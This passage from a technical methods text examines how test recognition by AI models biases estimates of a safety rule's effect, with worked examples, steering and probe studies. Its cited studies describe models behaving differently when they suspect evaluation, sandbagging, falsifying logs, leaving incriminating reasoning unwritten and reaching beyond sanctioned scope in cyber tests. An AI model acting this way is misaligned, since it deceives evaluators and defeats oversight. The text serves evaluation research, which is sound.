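Weak instruments also pull the two-stage least squares estimate towards that of ordinary regression, as the previous section described. Limited information maximum likelihood reduces this bias by choosing the b with the lowest Anderson–Rubin statistic. In Londschien's analysis of the schooling and wages of 3,010 young American men, the coefficient of log wages on a year of schooling was 0.073 with ordinary regression, 0.145 with two-stage least squares and 0.172 with limited information maximum likelihood. For a developer too, a large gap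 between the last two estimates would be a sign that the instruments may be weak. Kasenally and colleagues show that the bias is towards zero instead when the cause and the outcome come from separate samples, so a weak first stage would make the rule look less effective than it is.

### Standard errors when environments are few

The standard error of 0.044 in the three-environment example treats each run as independent, and it describes how precisely the developer knows the effect in those three environments. For a claim about environments in general, runs from the same environment are not independent, because they share a scenario, a set of tools and a way of displaying permissions. Clustered standard errors allow for any correlation between runs in the same environment and assume independence only between environments.

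The adjustment can be large. Kasenally and colleagues reanalysed a study that used changes in states' school-leaving laws as instruments to estimate how schooling affects support for the US Democratic Party. The first-stage F was about 41 when they treated individuals as independent, which made the instruments look strong. When they clustered by state, it fell to about 8.5, only just above the critical values for weak instruments, which were between 6 and 7.

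Clustering works well with many clusters, but a developer may have only a handful. The formula estimates the variance from differences between clusters, and three environments give little information about how much environments differ. A rough alternative is to treat each environment's estimate as a single data point. The three estimates in the example have a simple average of −0.28, with a standard error of 0.042 calculated from their spread. With three data points, the 95% interval should use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from −0.46 to −0.10, more than twice as wide. This method still assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve with similar spreads, which is doubtful when their standard errors range from 0.05 to 0.20.

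Clustering by environment also disables the J test if every environment has its own instrument. Each moment then gets a contribution from only one cluster, and the formula estimates the moment's variance as the square of that contribution. At the first-step estimate, every term in J is therefore a number divided by itself, so J can't exceed the number of environments. With three environments, J is at most 3, which is below the cutoff of 5.99, so the test would pass however badly the environments disagreed.

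To avoid this, each instrument should cover several clusters. A developer with 24 environments could sort them in advance into three groups of eight, by how often permissions matter, and use one instrument for each group. Eight environments per moment is still few, but the variance would at least reflect real differences between environments. Variations on one scenario should count as one cluster, so the 11 environments in the UK AI Security Institute's propensity study would arguably form only six clusters.

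Anderson–Rubin intervals do not solve this problem. *Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) recommends them over intervals based on standard errors because they remain valid when instruments are weak. But they also need a variance estimate, which is poor with three clusters. Clustering by environment also does not account for differences between training seeds, which the developer can measure only by training more than once.

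## When the tested model recognises the environment

In the regression across environments, a developer attributes to the rule any change in behaviour that accompanies a change in rule use. Training may also change how often the model recognises a test, or what it does after recognising one. The interaction instrument then affects behaviour through test recognition as well as through rule use, so the exclusion condition fails even if relevance and independence hold.

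### Harmless and harmful recognition

Let r₀ be the share of runs in which the earlier checkpoint recognises a test, and κ₀ the average effect of recognition on the probability of an unsanctioned action in those runs. Let r₁ and κ₁ be the corresponding values for the trained checkpoint. Recognition then contributes r₀κ₀ to the earlier checkpoint's rate of unsanctioned actions and r₁κ₁ to the trained checkpoint's. Its contribution to the total effect of training is the difference:

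r₁κ₁ − r₀κ₀ = κ₀(r₁ − r₀) + r₁(κ₁ − κ₀).

The first term on the right comes from a change in how often the model recognises a test, and the second from a change in how it responds.

If both checkpoints recognise 90% of runs as tests and respond to that recognition in the same way, both terms are zero and recognition does not affect the comparison. A high recognition rate alone therefore does not prove that the estimate of the rule's effect is biased, although it may make the result a poor predictor of behaviour in ordinary use.

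The second term is easy to overlook. In a hypothetical example, training raises recognition from 20% to 30% of runs and changes the effect of recognition from −0.10 to −0.25. Recognition contributes −0.02 before training and −0.075 after it, a change of −0.055. More frequent recognition accounts for −0.01 of this change, and the stronger response to recognition accounts for the other −0.045. The earlier regression with two mediators leaves out the stronger response because it uses a single κ for both checkpoints.

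### The bias from leaving recognition out

Take the simpler case first, where κ is the same for both checkpoints. The total effect in environment e is τₑ = βgₑ + κhₑ, where gₑ and hₑ are again the effects of training on rule use and on recognition. A developer who leaves recognition out fits a line through the origin, with slope Σgₑτₑ ÷ Σgₑ². Substituting for τₑ gives

estimate = β + κ × (Σgₑhₑ ÷ Σgₑ²).

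In the invented environments A to D, Σgₑhₑ is 0.37 and Σgₑ² is 0.81, so their ratio is 0.457. With β = −0.30 and κ = −0.20, the estimate is −0.30 − 0.20 × 0.457 = −0.39, and the developer would overstate the rule's benefit by almost a third. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Nor would more environments of the same kind, because both sums would grow together and their ratio would stay about the same.

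The correlation between the two first stages is a poor guide to this bias. Across A to D the correlation is −0.83, because training tends to raise recognition most where it raises rule use least. The estimate still overstates the rule's effect, because training raises both mediators in every environment and a line through the origin has no other term to account for the average improvement. Adding an intercept would absorb that average, but the negative correlation would then bias the estimate downward, to −0.17. The same four environments can therefore give an estimate that is too large or too small, depending on whether the developer includes an intercept.

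When the response to recognition also changes, the full contribution of recognition from the previous formula replaces κhₑ. Suppose both checkpoints recognise 40% of runs in every environment, but recognition has no effect on the earlier checkpoint and an effect of −0.20 on the trained one. Recognition then contributes −0.08 to the total effect in every environment, and the estimate for the rule is −0.47. Adding the change in recognition as a second mediator would not help, because that change is zero in all four environments. The developer would instead have to add the trained checkpoint's recognition rate as a predictor, with κ₁ − κ₀ as its slope. If the change in recognition also stays in the regression, the developer has to estimate three unknowns from four environments.

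### Evidence that training changes recognition

OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 recognised alignment tests much more often as training progressed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. In capability tests, the share of runs in which it said this stayed at zero.

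In a before-and-after study, further training can raise recognition even if it has no safety content, so a sham-trained checkpoint is useful here too. The increase also depended on the type of environment, which matters because the interaction instrument uses differences between environments.

The changes were less uniform between the end of that stage and the model's release, a period that included alignment training. For this period, Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story.

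| Environment | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the first environment, the model has an incentive to falsify records of values that exceed a limit. In the second, it learns that a high score on a set of questions will have an undesirable consequence, such as losing the chance of deployment, and the misaligned action is to underperform on purpose. In a third, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

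The fall of 94.5 points in the Log Falsification result may show that the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may show that the model learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI was still working on ways to distinguish the two. A developer who attributed the whole fall to the intended lesson would be assuming that the first explanation is correct.

Smaller open models also change between training stages in how often they appear to mention recognising the environment. Heidari and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark to successive checkpoints of Olmo3, a model family whose developer publishes intermediate versions. A language-model judge found some sign of stated recognition in 0.9% of the 32-billion-parameter base model's answers, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning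 model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures at the same stages were 0.5%, 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2%. Almost all of the later cases were weak or ambiguous remarks, so these figures are better evidence of a change in what the models write than in what they recognise.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported improvements over Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, along with significantly more stated recognition than in prior models. The two released models differ in too many ways for this to show that recognition caused any of the improvement, but the pattern should concern developers because it is what the second route would produce.

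### Does recognition change behaviour?

None of this would bias the estimate if κ were zero for both checkpoints. The evidence on κ is mixed, and some of it points in the opposite direction to the example.

The anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI is one of the more direct sources of evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test had causally influenced its rate of misaligned behaviour in the study. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed the rate of covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the model and the scenario stay the same. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites studies that link models' spontaneous statements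 that they are being tested with more refusals and higher safety scores, but this correlation may arise because a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

Successive models can also respond very differently to a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment on two Anthropic models in a honeypot, an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. One added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

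| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | −23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | −46 points |

The percentages are the shares of runs in which the model cheated. The apparent improvement from one model to the next doubles when the environment includes the line. The research used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured the effect of the line rather than of recognition itself. But if a before-and-after comparison of two checkpoints behaved like this, the change in how the model responds to the line would contribute as much to the measured difference as everything else combined.

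Other researchers have found a much smaller effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. In every condition, 11 of the 15 models stated that they were being tested in fewer than 5% of runs. These statements did not explain the gap between the two channels, and excluding the runs that contained them widened the gap for some models, for example from 0.192 to 0.214.

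These results make it unreasonable to assume that recognition always matters. But they mostly concern recognition that the models state, and the Knecht result comes from open-weight models. The Fable comparison is consistent with the idea that older models noticed tests without changing their behaviour much. A developer would have to estimate κ for its own checkpoints.

Recognition can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which placed the model in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to be open by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. In its written reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated.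 If it attacks such targets only when it correctly concludes that they are not real, recognition raises the rate of unsanctioned actions, but the institute had not yet established whether it does. If κ were +0.20 in environments A to D, ignoring recognition would give an estimated effect of −0.21 instead of −0.30, making the rule look less useful than it is. Experiments that steer a model's internal activations have also found effects that differ in direction between models.

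### Measuring recognition

The obvious response is to measure recognition and include it in the regression. Researchers measure recognition in three main ways, which give different results.

**Stated recognition** is the easiest to measure. A language-model judge reads the written reasoning and flags remarks about being tested. The rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces the rules for one widely used judge. That judge must give a score of at least 7 out of 10 when a model writes, unprompted and with reasons, that it is role-playing. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when uncertain. A remark about role-play that counts as strong evidence under the first set of rules might count for little under the second, so a developer can't compare rates across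 studies that used different judges.

Even the same judge may detect recognition less reliably in one checkpoint than in another. During o3's training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight from outside the scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice this. A judge that looked for the words "test" and "evaluation" would miss more cases in the later checkpoint than in the earlier one.

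**Direct questioning** means asking the model whether it was in a test. If the developer asks after the run has ended, the question can't affect the outcome. But the answer shows whether the model can identify a test when asked, not whether it did so while acting. The developer also needs to ask about real work, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would appear to recognise tests perfectly.

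**Internal readouts** use the model's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, which is a direction in the activations that separates two sets of prompts. A run's score is its position along that direction. Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer scored a randomly chosen benchmark prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real chat more than 70% of the time (chance is 50%). Random directions did not do this. The result doesn't establish that the model recognised the benchmark prompts as tests, because they can differ from real chats in other ways that the probe picks up.

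Testing whether such tools work on individual runs requires knowing in which runs the model recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an attempt to train a model that marks those runs. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional series of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave evaluation out of its written reasoning but keep adding the sign.

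On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the original model's reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question in 34.5% of runs. After the training, this fell to 17.0%, while the sign appeared in 99.7% of runs. Training can evidently remove many of the statements without removing their cause. The researchers then tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts based on which words an activation makes more likely, and a method in which a copy of the model answers questions about the activations. None reliably predicted whether the sign would appear.

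This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a probe as the second mediator, but the probes may have failed partly because the sign used as a label doesn't always track recognition. In a set of agentic scenarios, which resemble the permissions tests more closely than MMLU does, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of runs even when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation.

The following table gives recent rates for successive models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports the results from Anthropic's system card. The GPT figures come from OpenAI. The Mythos figures come from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

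| Models compared | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Mentioned it unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Stated recognition in simulated coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Stated recognition in Apollo Research's tests | 27.7% | 41.1% |
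| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Internal readouts linked recognition to a choice | 35% | 43% |

The two Opus rows matter most for the method because the measures moved in opposite directions. Secondary accounts differ on how much correct identification rose, but they give the same figures for unprompted mentions. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that correct identification rose from 72% to 80%. On either account, a developer who relied on what the model wrote unprompted would have recorded a fall in recognition, although questioning showed a rise. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described rates of recognition as significant and said the model did not always verbalise it.

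The Mythos measure combines r and κ in one number. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge gives it a high score only if the readouts connect recognition to something the model does. A rise from 35% to 43% could therefore mean more recognition or more response to it, and it doesn't show whether the response made behaviour better or worse. cheema criticises the card for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, which is a fair criticism for this purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues more generally that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

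### Why adding measured recognition may not close the route

Missed cases of recognition don't distort the estimate for the rule if, when the model recognises an environment, it says so at the same rate at both checkpoints and in every environment.

A problem arises when training changes the fraction of recognised tests in which the model states that it is being tested. Suppose the earlier checkpoint recognises 20% of runs as tests in each of environments A to D and states this in half of those runs. The trained checkpoint recognises more runs as tests, as in the original table, but states this in only a fifth of them.

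| Environment | True change in recognition | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | −0.04 |
| B | +0.3 | 0.00 |
| C | +0.4 | +0.02 |
| D | +0.2 | −0.02 |

Putting the measured changes into the regression gives an estimate of −0.45 for the rule's effect. The true effect is −0.30, and the developer would get closer to it by ignoring recognition, which gives −0.39. The developer could detect the error from the estimate for recognition, −1.79, because no cause can lower a probability by more than 1. Adding an intercept would give the correct −0.30 in this example, but only because the earlier checkpoint recognised the same share of runs in every environment.

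There is reason to expect this sort of change. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The cause was still under investigation, and OpenAI was fairly confident it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. A developer therefore can't assume the fraction stayed constant just because nobody tried to change it.

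Random error leaves the route partly open. Suppose each environment's measured change in recognition equals the true change plus an error unrelated to anything else. Let ρ be the reliability of the measure, the share of its variation that is genuine after accounting for rule use. With many environments like A to D, the estimate for the rule approaches

β + (1 − ρ) × (bias from leaving recognition out).

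A perfect measure of recognition has ρ = 1 and removes the bias of −0.09. If the measure's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, ρ is about 0.45 and the estimate is −0.35, so adjusting for recognition removes less than half of the bias. More runs reduce sampling error, but not the error from a judge who misreads certain scenarios.

Some evaluators instead discard the runs in which the model states that it is being tested. This is simple, but it keeps the runs in which the model recognises the test without saying so. If a checkpoint recognises the test in 40 of 100 runs and states this in 10 of them, then 30 of the 90 remaining runs still involve recognition. The filter can also leave the checkpoints with different mixes of scenarios. If the trained checkpoint voices suspicion mainly in hard scenarios, discarding those runs makes its remaining scenarios easier on average.

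OpenAI simulated coding work by having GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continue 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, starting from the same point in each task. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, or 53% fewer. Astra stated that it recognised the environment in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When tasks where either model stated this were excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

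A rough calculation supports OpenAI's reading that stated recognition doesn't explain the improvement. If flags were spread evenly over tasks, and recognition prevented all serious misbehaviour in the additional 6.8% of tasks, it would account for about 5 of the 39 fewer flags. Silent recognition is harder to exclude. If Sol never recognised the simulation, Astra would have to recognise it in about 53% of tasks, and avoid all serious misbehaviour in them, to explain the whole difference. That seems a lot for tasks drawn from real work, but a smaller share would be enough if the tasks that invite serious misbehaviour also look the most like tests.

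Recognition could explain far more of the result in Apollo Research's tests of Astra. In one test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's six environments, Astra stated that it recognised the environment in 41.1% of runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had no access to Sol's written reasoning, so it could not calculate how the rate of stated recognition differed between the two models. Given Astra's recognition rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

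## Using cues and internal steering as instruments for recognition

A developer can change recognition as well as measure it. Suppose a random half of a checkpoint's runs contain a cue that makes the model less likely to take the scenario for a test. The cue is then an instrument for recognition, the cause under study. If the cue affects behaviour only through recognition, the ratio estimator gives κ, the effect of recognition on behaviour. The comparison doesn't involve training, so the developer can repeat it on the checkpoints from before and after the intervention to see whether κ changed.

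The developer can add a cue to the prompt, such as a statement that the conversation is an evaluation. The developer can also insert a sentence into the model's written reasoning, such as a remark that the user might be testing it, and let the model continue from there. With access to the model's internals, the developer can steer it, usually by finding a direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones and adding it to the model's activations.

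### The conditions and a worked example

Most experiments on recognition measure refusals of harmful requests rather than unsanctioned actions, so most of this section uses refusal as the outcome. The developer can easily ensure independence by choosing at random which runs get the cue. Relevance means that the cue changes how often the model recognises a test.

Exclusion means that the cue changes refusals only by changing recognition. Telling the model that real customers will receive the output may make the scenario look less like a test, but it also gives the model a reason to be careful. The no-defiers assumption means that a cue meant to lower recognition does not raise it in any run. An unprompted assurance that "this is not a test" might raise it by making the model suspicious.

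In an invented example, steering lowers recognition from 0.50 to 0.10 and refusals from 0.60 to 0.40. The ratio is

(0.40 − 0.60) ÷ (0.10 − 0.50) = 0.50,

so recognising a test appears to raise the probability of refusal by 50 percentage points in the runs whose recognition the steering changed. Now suppose that half of the fall in refusals came from the steering acting on refusal directly. Recognition then accounts for a fall of only 0.10, and its effect is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. The four observed rates are the same in both cases.

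As in the earlier examples, the error is the direct effect divided by the first stage, so it would be larger if the steering had changed recognition less.

Cues can help estimate how much of an improvement came through test recognition, even if they also affect behaviour directly. Suppose training lowers unsanctioned actions by 0.15 in the ordinary environments, and by 0.095 when a cue prevents both checkpoints from recognising a test. The difference, 0.055, is the part of the improvement that came through recognition. If the cue also makes both checkpoints more careful by the same amount, that effect cancels in the subtraction. It doesn't cancel if training changed how the model responds to the cue itself. If the cue removes only some of the recognition, the difference measures only part of recognition's contribution.

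### How strongly cues and steering change recognition

Similar-looking cues can have very different first stages. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to print § when it believes it is in a test, and reports how often the model printed it under different system prompts.

| Condition | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) |
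|---|---|---|
| No statement about testing | 5.0% | 99.7% |
| "Evaluation" line | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| "Deployment" line | 3.3% | 98.3% |
| "Not an evaluation" line | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Steering toward evaluation | 40.8% | 99.9% |
| Steering toward deployment | 0.2% | 90.6% |

The deployment line barely changed the rate, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation, as the researchers point out. The other two lines had large effects, but they may affect an ordinary model less. This model learned the sign from documents about evaluation, so the word "evaluation" might prompt it directly.

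The effect of steering also varies across models. Heidari and colleagues steered four models toward evaluation and had a judge score their stated recognition from 0 to 3. The largest rise in the average score was about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. Steering away from evaluation did not consistently lower the score, because the models rarely stated recognition even without steering. In the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers. Because an empty answer contains no unsanctioned action, steering that breaks the model can make it appear safer.

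A change to the task can strongly affect recognition and still be a poor instrument. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition in agentic scenarios depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated recognition even in capable models. But those instructions may also affect how carefully a model considers a request, so removing them could change its behaviour for reasons other than recognition.

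Deleting a statement of recognition from the model's reasoning is a weaker instrument than it looks. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a statement and let the model continue. In about two thirds of the continuations, the model stated the same kind of recognition again, and in roughly half of those it did so in the next sentence.

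Defiers are a realistic concern too. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that steering is often unreliable and sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. As with rule use, running each prompt repeatedly can reveal some defiers.

### The neuron study

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct test so far of whether an internal change affects refusal only through recognition. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 176 harmful agent tasks, five times each. A language-model judge marked the passages where the model's reasoning suggested that it was being tested. The model has 1.77 million neurons, each a single number computed inside one of its layers. The researchers compared each neuron's average activation in the sentences containing those passages with its average in the rest of the same reasoning, then ranked the neurons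 by the size of the difference in standard deviations.

They held between 1,000 and 30,000 of the top-ranked neurons fixed while the model worked on a task, each at its average activation outside the marked sentences. As a control, they did the same to random neurons, using equal numbers from each layer and excluding the 50,000 highest-ranked.

The first stage was large. Across QwQ-32B and three Olmo checkpoints, holding 5,000 of the chosen neurons fixed reduced stated recognition from between 12.6% and 51.8% in the main experiments to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect. Accuracy on general science, mathematics and instruction-following tests did not fall much, so the intervention had not simply broken the models.

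To test the exclusion condition, Feng and colleagues used about 400 unsafe requests on which QwQ-32B stated no recognition with or without the intervention. If the neurons affected refusal only through stated recognition, the refusal rate would not have changed. Holding 30,000 chosen neurons fixed lowered the rate from 0.565 to 0.464, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it only to 0.545. Most of the fall was therefore specific to the chosen neurons, and a loss of stated recognition could not explain it.

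The intervention could still have lowered the refusal rate either by weakening unstated recognition or by acting on refusal directly. To separate these explanations, the researchers estimated a refusal direction in each layer by taking the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it usually refuses and on prompts it usually complies with. They then repeated the intervention but undid the part of each layer's change that lay along this direction. With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rate was 0.597 without any intervention, 0.540 with the plain intervention and 0.573 with the refusal component restored. The difference of 0.033 between the last two rates is the direct effect. The researchers divided the other 0.024 of the drop according to whether the model had stated recognition in the original run.

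| Neurons held fixed | Total fall in refusals | Stated text | Unstated recognition and other internal changes | Direct effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.031 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 0.093 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The brackets give 95% intervals for the shares. The 39–47% is an upper bound on the contribution of unstated recognition, because it includes every other internal change the intervention caused. The direct share could be larger than the 48–57% in the table, since a difference between averages doesn't capture every direction that affects refusal. A developer who attributed the whole fall to recognition would overstate its effect by a factor of about two, as in the invented example.

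Whether the direct effect violates exclusion depends on what counts as recognition. If the activity of these neurons is the model's recognition, then their push along the refusal direction is one way recognition causes refusal, and it belongs in κ. If the set mixes neurons for recognition with neurons for refusal, the push is a separate route. Based on the weights, only 111 of the 30,000 neurons were strongly aligned with the refusal direction, about four times as many as in random sets. That looks more like a mixture, although alignment shows only a neuron's immediate contribution and not its effects through later layers. A developer could repeat the intervention without those 111 neurons and see whether recognition still falls while refusals stay up.

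If strengthening the intervention keeps changing the outcome after the first stage has levelled off, the instrument must be acting through something other than the measured cause. This happened on the agent tasks. Holding 1,000 neurons fixed removed most stated recognition and left refusals close to their original level. With more neurons held fixed, stated recognition remained near zero but refusals kept falling.

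*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly considers two routes by which steering another internal state, the model's confidence, could make it abstain from answering. Steering could change the confidence itself or the rule by which the model turns confidence into a decision to abstain. The study used mediation analysis, which, unlike instrumental-variable analysis, requires the measured mediators to be free of confounding.

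### Tests of capability and tests of safety

A model may think a test is checking what it can do or what it will refuse to do, and its behaviour differs between the two cases. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because the model often said it was being tested on them. A grader sorted these statements by whether they described a test of capability, such as following instructions, or of safety, such as the model's boundaries. The model complied in 57% of the runs with capability statements and 25% of those with safety statements, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap was 24 points when the researchers steered the model away from recognizing tests and 46 points when they steered it toward recognizing them.

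These gaps are correlations, so the researchers also inserted statements at random points in reasoning that had contained none. They sampled 50 continuations per statement for each of 52 prompts. The model refused in 48.8% of continuations after a remark that the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, 58.7% after a remark that the user might be testing it, and 70.7% after a remark about its ability to refuse. The 21.9 percentage-point difference between the first and last remarks is causal because only the inserted words differed.

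The effect of recognition compared with no recognition is less clear. Every inserted remark produced more refusals than the 42.3% in the original runs, but interrupting the reasoning with any sentence that begins with "Wait" might have had some effect. Inserting a sentence on a neutral subject would test this. The remark about refusing also mentions the outcome, so it could prompt a refusal even if it didn't change how the model interpreted the situation.

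If recognition covers two causes with different effects, a single ratio can have the wrong sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognising a capability test raises the probability of refusal by 0.10 and recognising a safety test raises it by 0.40. Steering moves 20% of runs from no recognition to capability recognition, and another 10% from safety recognition to capability recognition. Total recognition rises by 0.20. Refusals change by 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.30 = −0.01, so the ratio is −0.05. Recognition would appear to make refusal slightly less likely, although both kinds make it more likely. There are no defiers, because no run loses recognition. The sign is wrong because some runs switch from safety to capability recognition, which lowers refusals without changing total recognition.

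Steering may well do this in practice. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered toward recognition, the share of recognition statements about capability alone rose from 29% to 57%, and the share about safety alone fell from 44% to 19%. They caution that the steering also changed which runs contained any such statement, so they can't tell whether individual runs switched.

To fix this, the developer can treat the two kinds of recognition as separate mediators and use at least two instruments that change them in different proportions. For example, one cue could suggest a test of skill and another a test of conduct. The developer could then solve for the two effects, as in the regression across environments.

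### Effects that differ in direction between models

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three models by editing their weights along a direction associated with reasoning about tests. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a named university, and counted how often each model carried them out with the tool provided.

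| Model | Steered away from recognition | No steering | Steered toward recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |

In QwQ and the DeepSeek model, steering toward recognition increased harmful actions. In Qwen3, steering away from recognition doubled harmful actions, while steering toward it made little difference. The paper's later version, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also reports effects that vary in size and direction across models.

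The result for QwQ is the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found in the same model, where suppressing recognition made it refuse less. The two studies may have changed different kinds of recognition. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered QwQ toward recognition on HarmBench, the rate at which it regarded the task as hypothetical also rose, from 28% to 59%, and a model that thinks nobody will be harmed has less reason to refuse. Feng and colleagues told their judge to separate suspicions of a test from suspicions that the scenario was fictional, and used only the former to find their neurons. A model that thinks testers are checking its conduct has more reason to refuse. The tasks and steering methods differed too, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

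The table also can't be used to estimate κ, because Abdelnabi and Salem measured recognition on other prompts. On HarmBench, where they did measure it, steering QwQ away from recognition lowered the rate of stated recognition from 22.9% to zero but did not significantly change how often the model carried out the task, as scored by their judge. They suspect the judge missed partial compliance. A developer should record recognition and behaviour in the same runs, or at least on the same tasks, and shouldn't use a κ estimated on another model.

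### Controls

Any steering experiment needs a matched random intervention that disturbs the model equally without targeting recognition. For example, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of factual accuracy, found that steering along a learned direction changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, while steering along random directions or directions at right angles to it had no significant effect.

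Random interventions sometimes do have an effect. In the neuron study, holding 30,000 random neurons fixed lowered an internal recognition score on prompts by 1.07, compared with 1.98 for the chosen neurons. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a finding by Read and colleagues that unrelated steering directions can suppress recognition as effectively as dedicated ones. Models can also sometimes detect changes to their activations. According to the LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, this detection doesn't depend on what the added direction represents. If detecting the change affects a model's behaviour separately from recognition, the developer can estimate that effect with a random intervention of the same size.

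A random control can't reveal a side effect specific to the chosen direction, such as an overlap with refusal. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) shows how such a side effect can go unnoticed. The researchers kept the questions and the steering fixed but changed how the answer options were encoded. On one dataset, the steering followed the encoding used to build the direction more closely than it followed the meaning of the answers.

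Using several different kinds of instruments helps because they are unlikely to share a side effect. A prompt line, an inserted sentence and a change to activations should give similar estimates if all three work only through recognition and affect similar runs. Comparing two steering directions built from similar prompts is a weaker check. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the data determine a unique steering direction, which is another reason not to rely on a single one.

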